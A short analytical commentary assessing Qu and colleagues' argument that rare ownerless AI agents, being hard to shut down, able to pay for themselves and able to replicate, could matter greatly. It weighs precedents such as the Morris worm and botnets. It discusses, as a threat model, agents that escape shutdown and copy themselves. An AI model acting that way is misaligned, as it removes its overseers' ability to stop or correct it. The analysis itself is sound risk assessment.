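Qu and colleagues argue that even rare self-sovereign agents may have a disproportionate impact if they are hard to shut down, pay for themselves and can replicate. They cite early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains as precedents, all of which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

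These precedents are a biased sample, because people remember the marginal technologies that became important and forget the many that didn't. They also show only that something rare can become common, not that it matters while it is still rare. A botnet does damage because it controls many machines, and a blockchain with only a few users would matter little.

The claim is stronger if "rare" refers to releases rather than running copies. Morris made one release, which disrupted most of the major research centers in the United States and led agencies to set up computer emergency response centers. Hu and Fangting say that a single immortal, ownerless agent would be enough for the category to exist. But they compare such agents to domestic animals that have gone wild, and free-ranging cats kill more than a billion birds a year in the United States because there are so many cats.

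How much a rare release matters also depends on how its harm compares with that of common ones. Suppose 10,000 nuisance releases each cause $100 in damage, for a total of $1 million. Estimates of the Morris worm's damage range from $100,000 to $10 million, or from a tenth of that total to ten times as much.

Qu and colleagues are therefore right that rarity alone is no reason to ignore ownerless agents, but their argument applies only to agents that can multiply or do great harm individually. An agent that can't copy itself, earns a few dollars a week and has no access to anything important would matter very little, even if nobody could switch it off.
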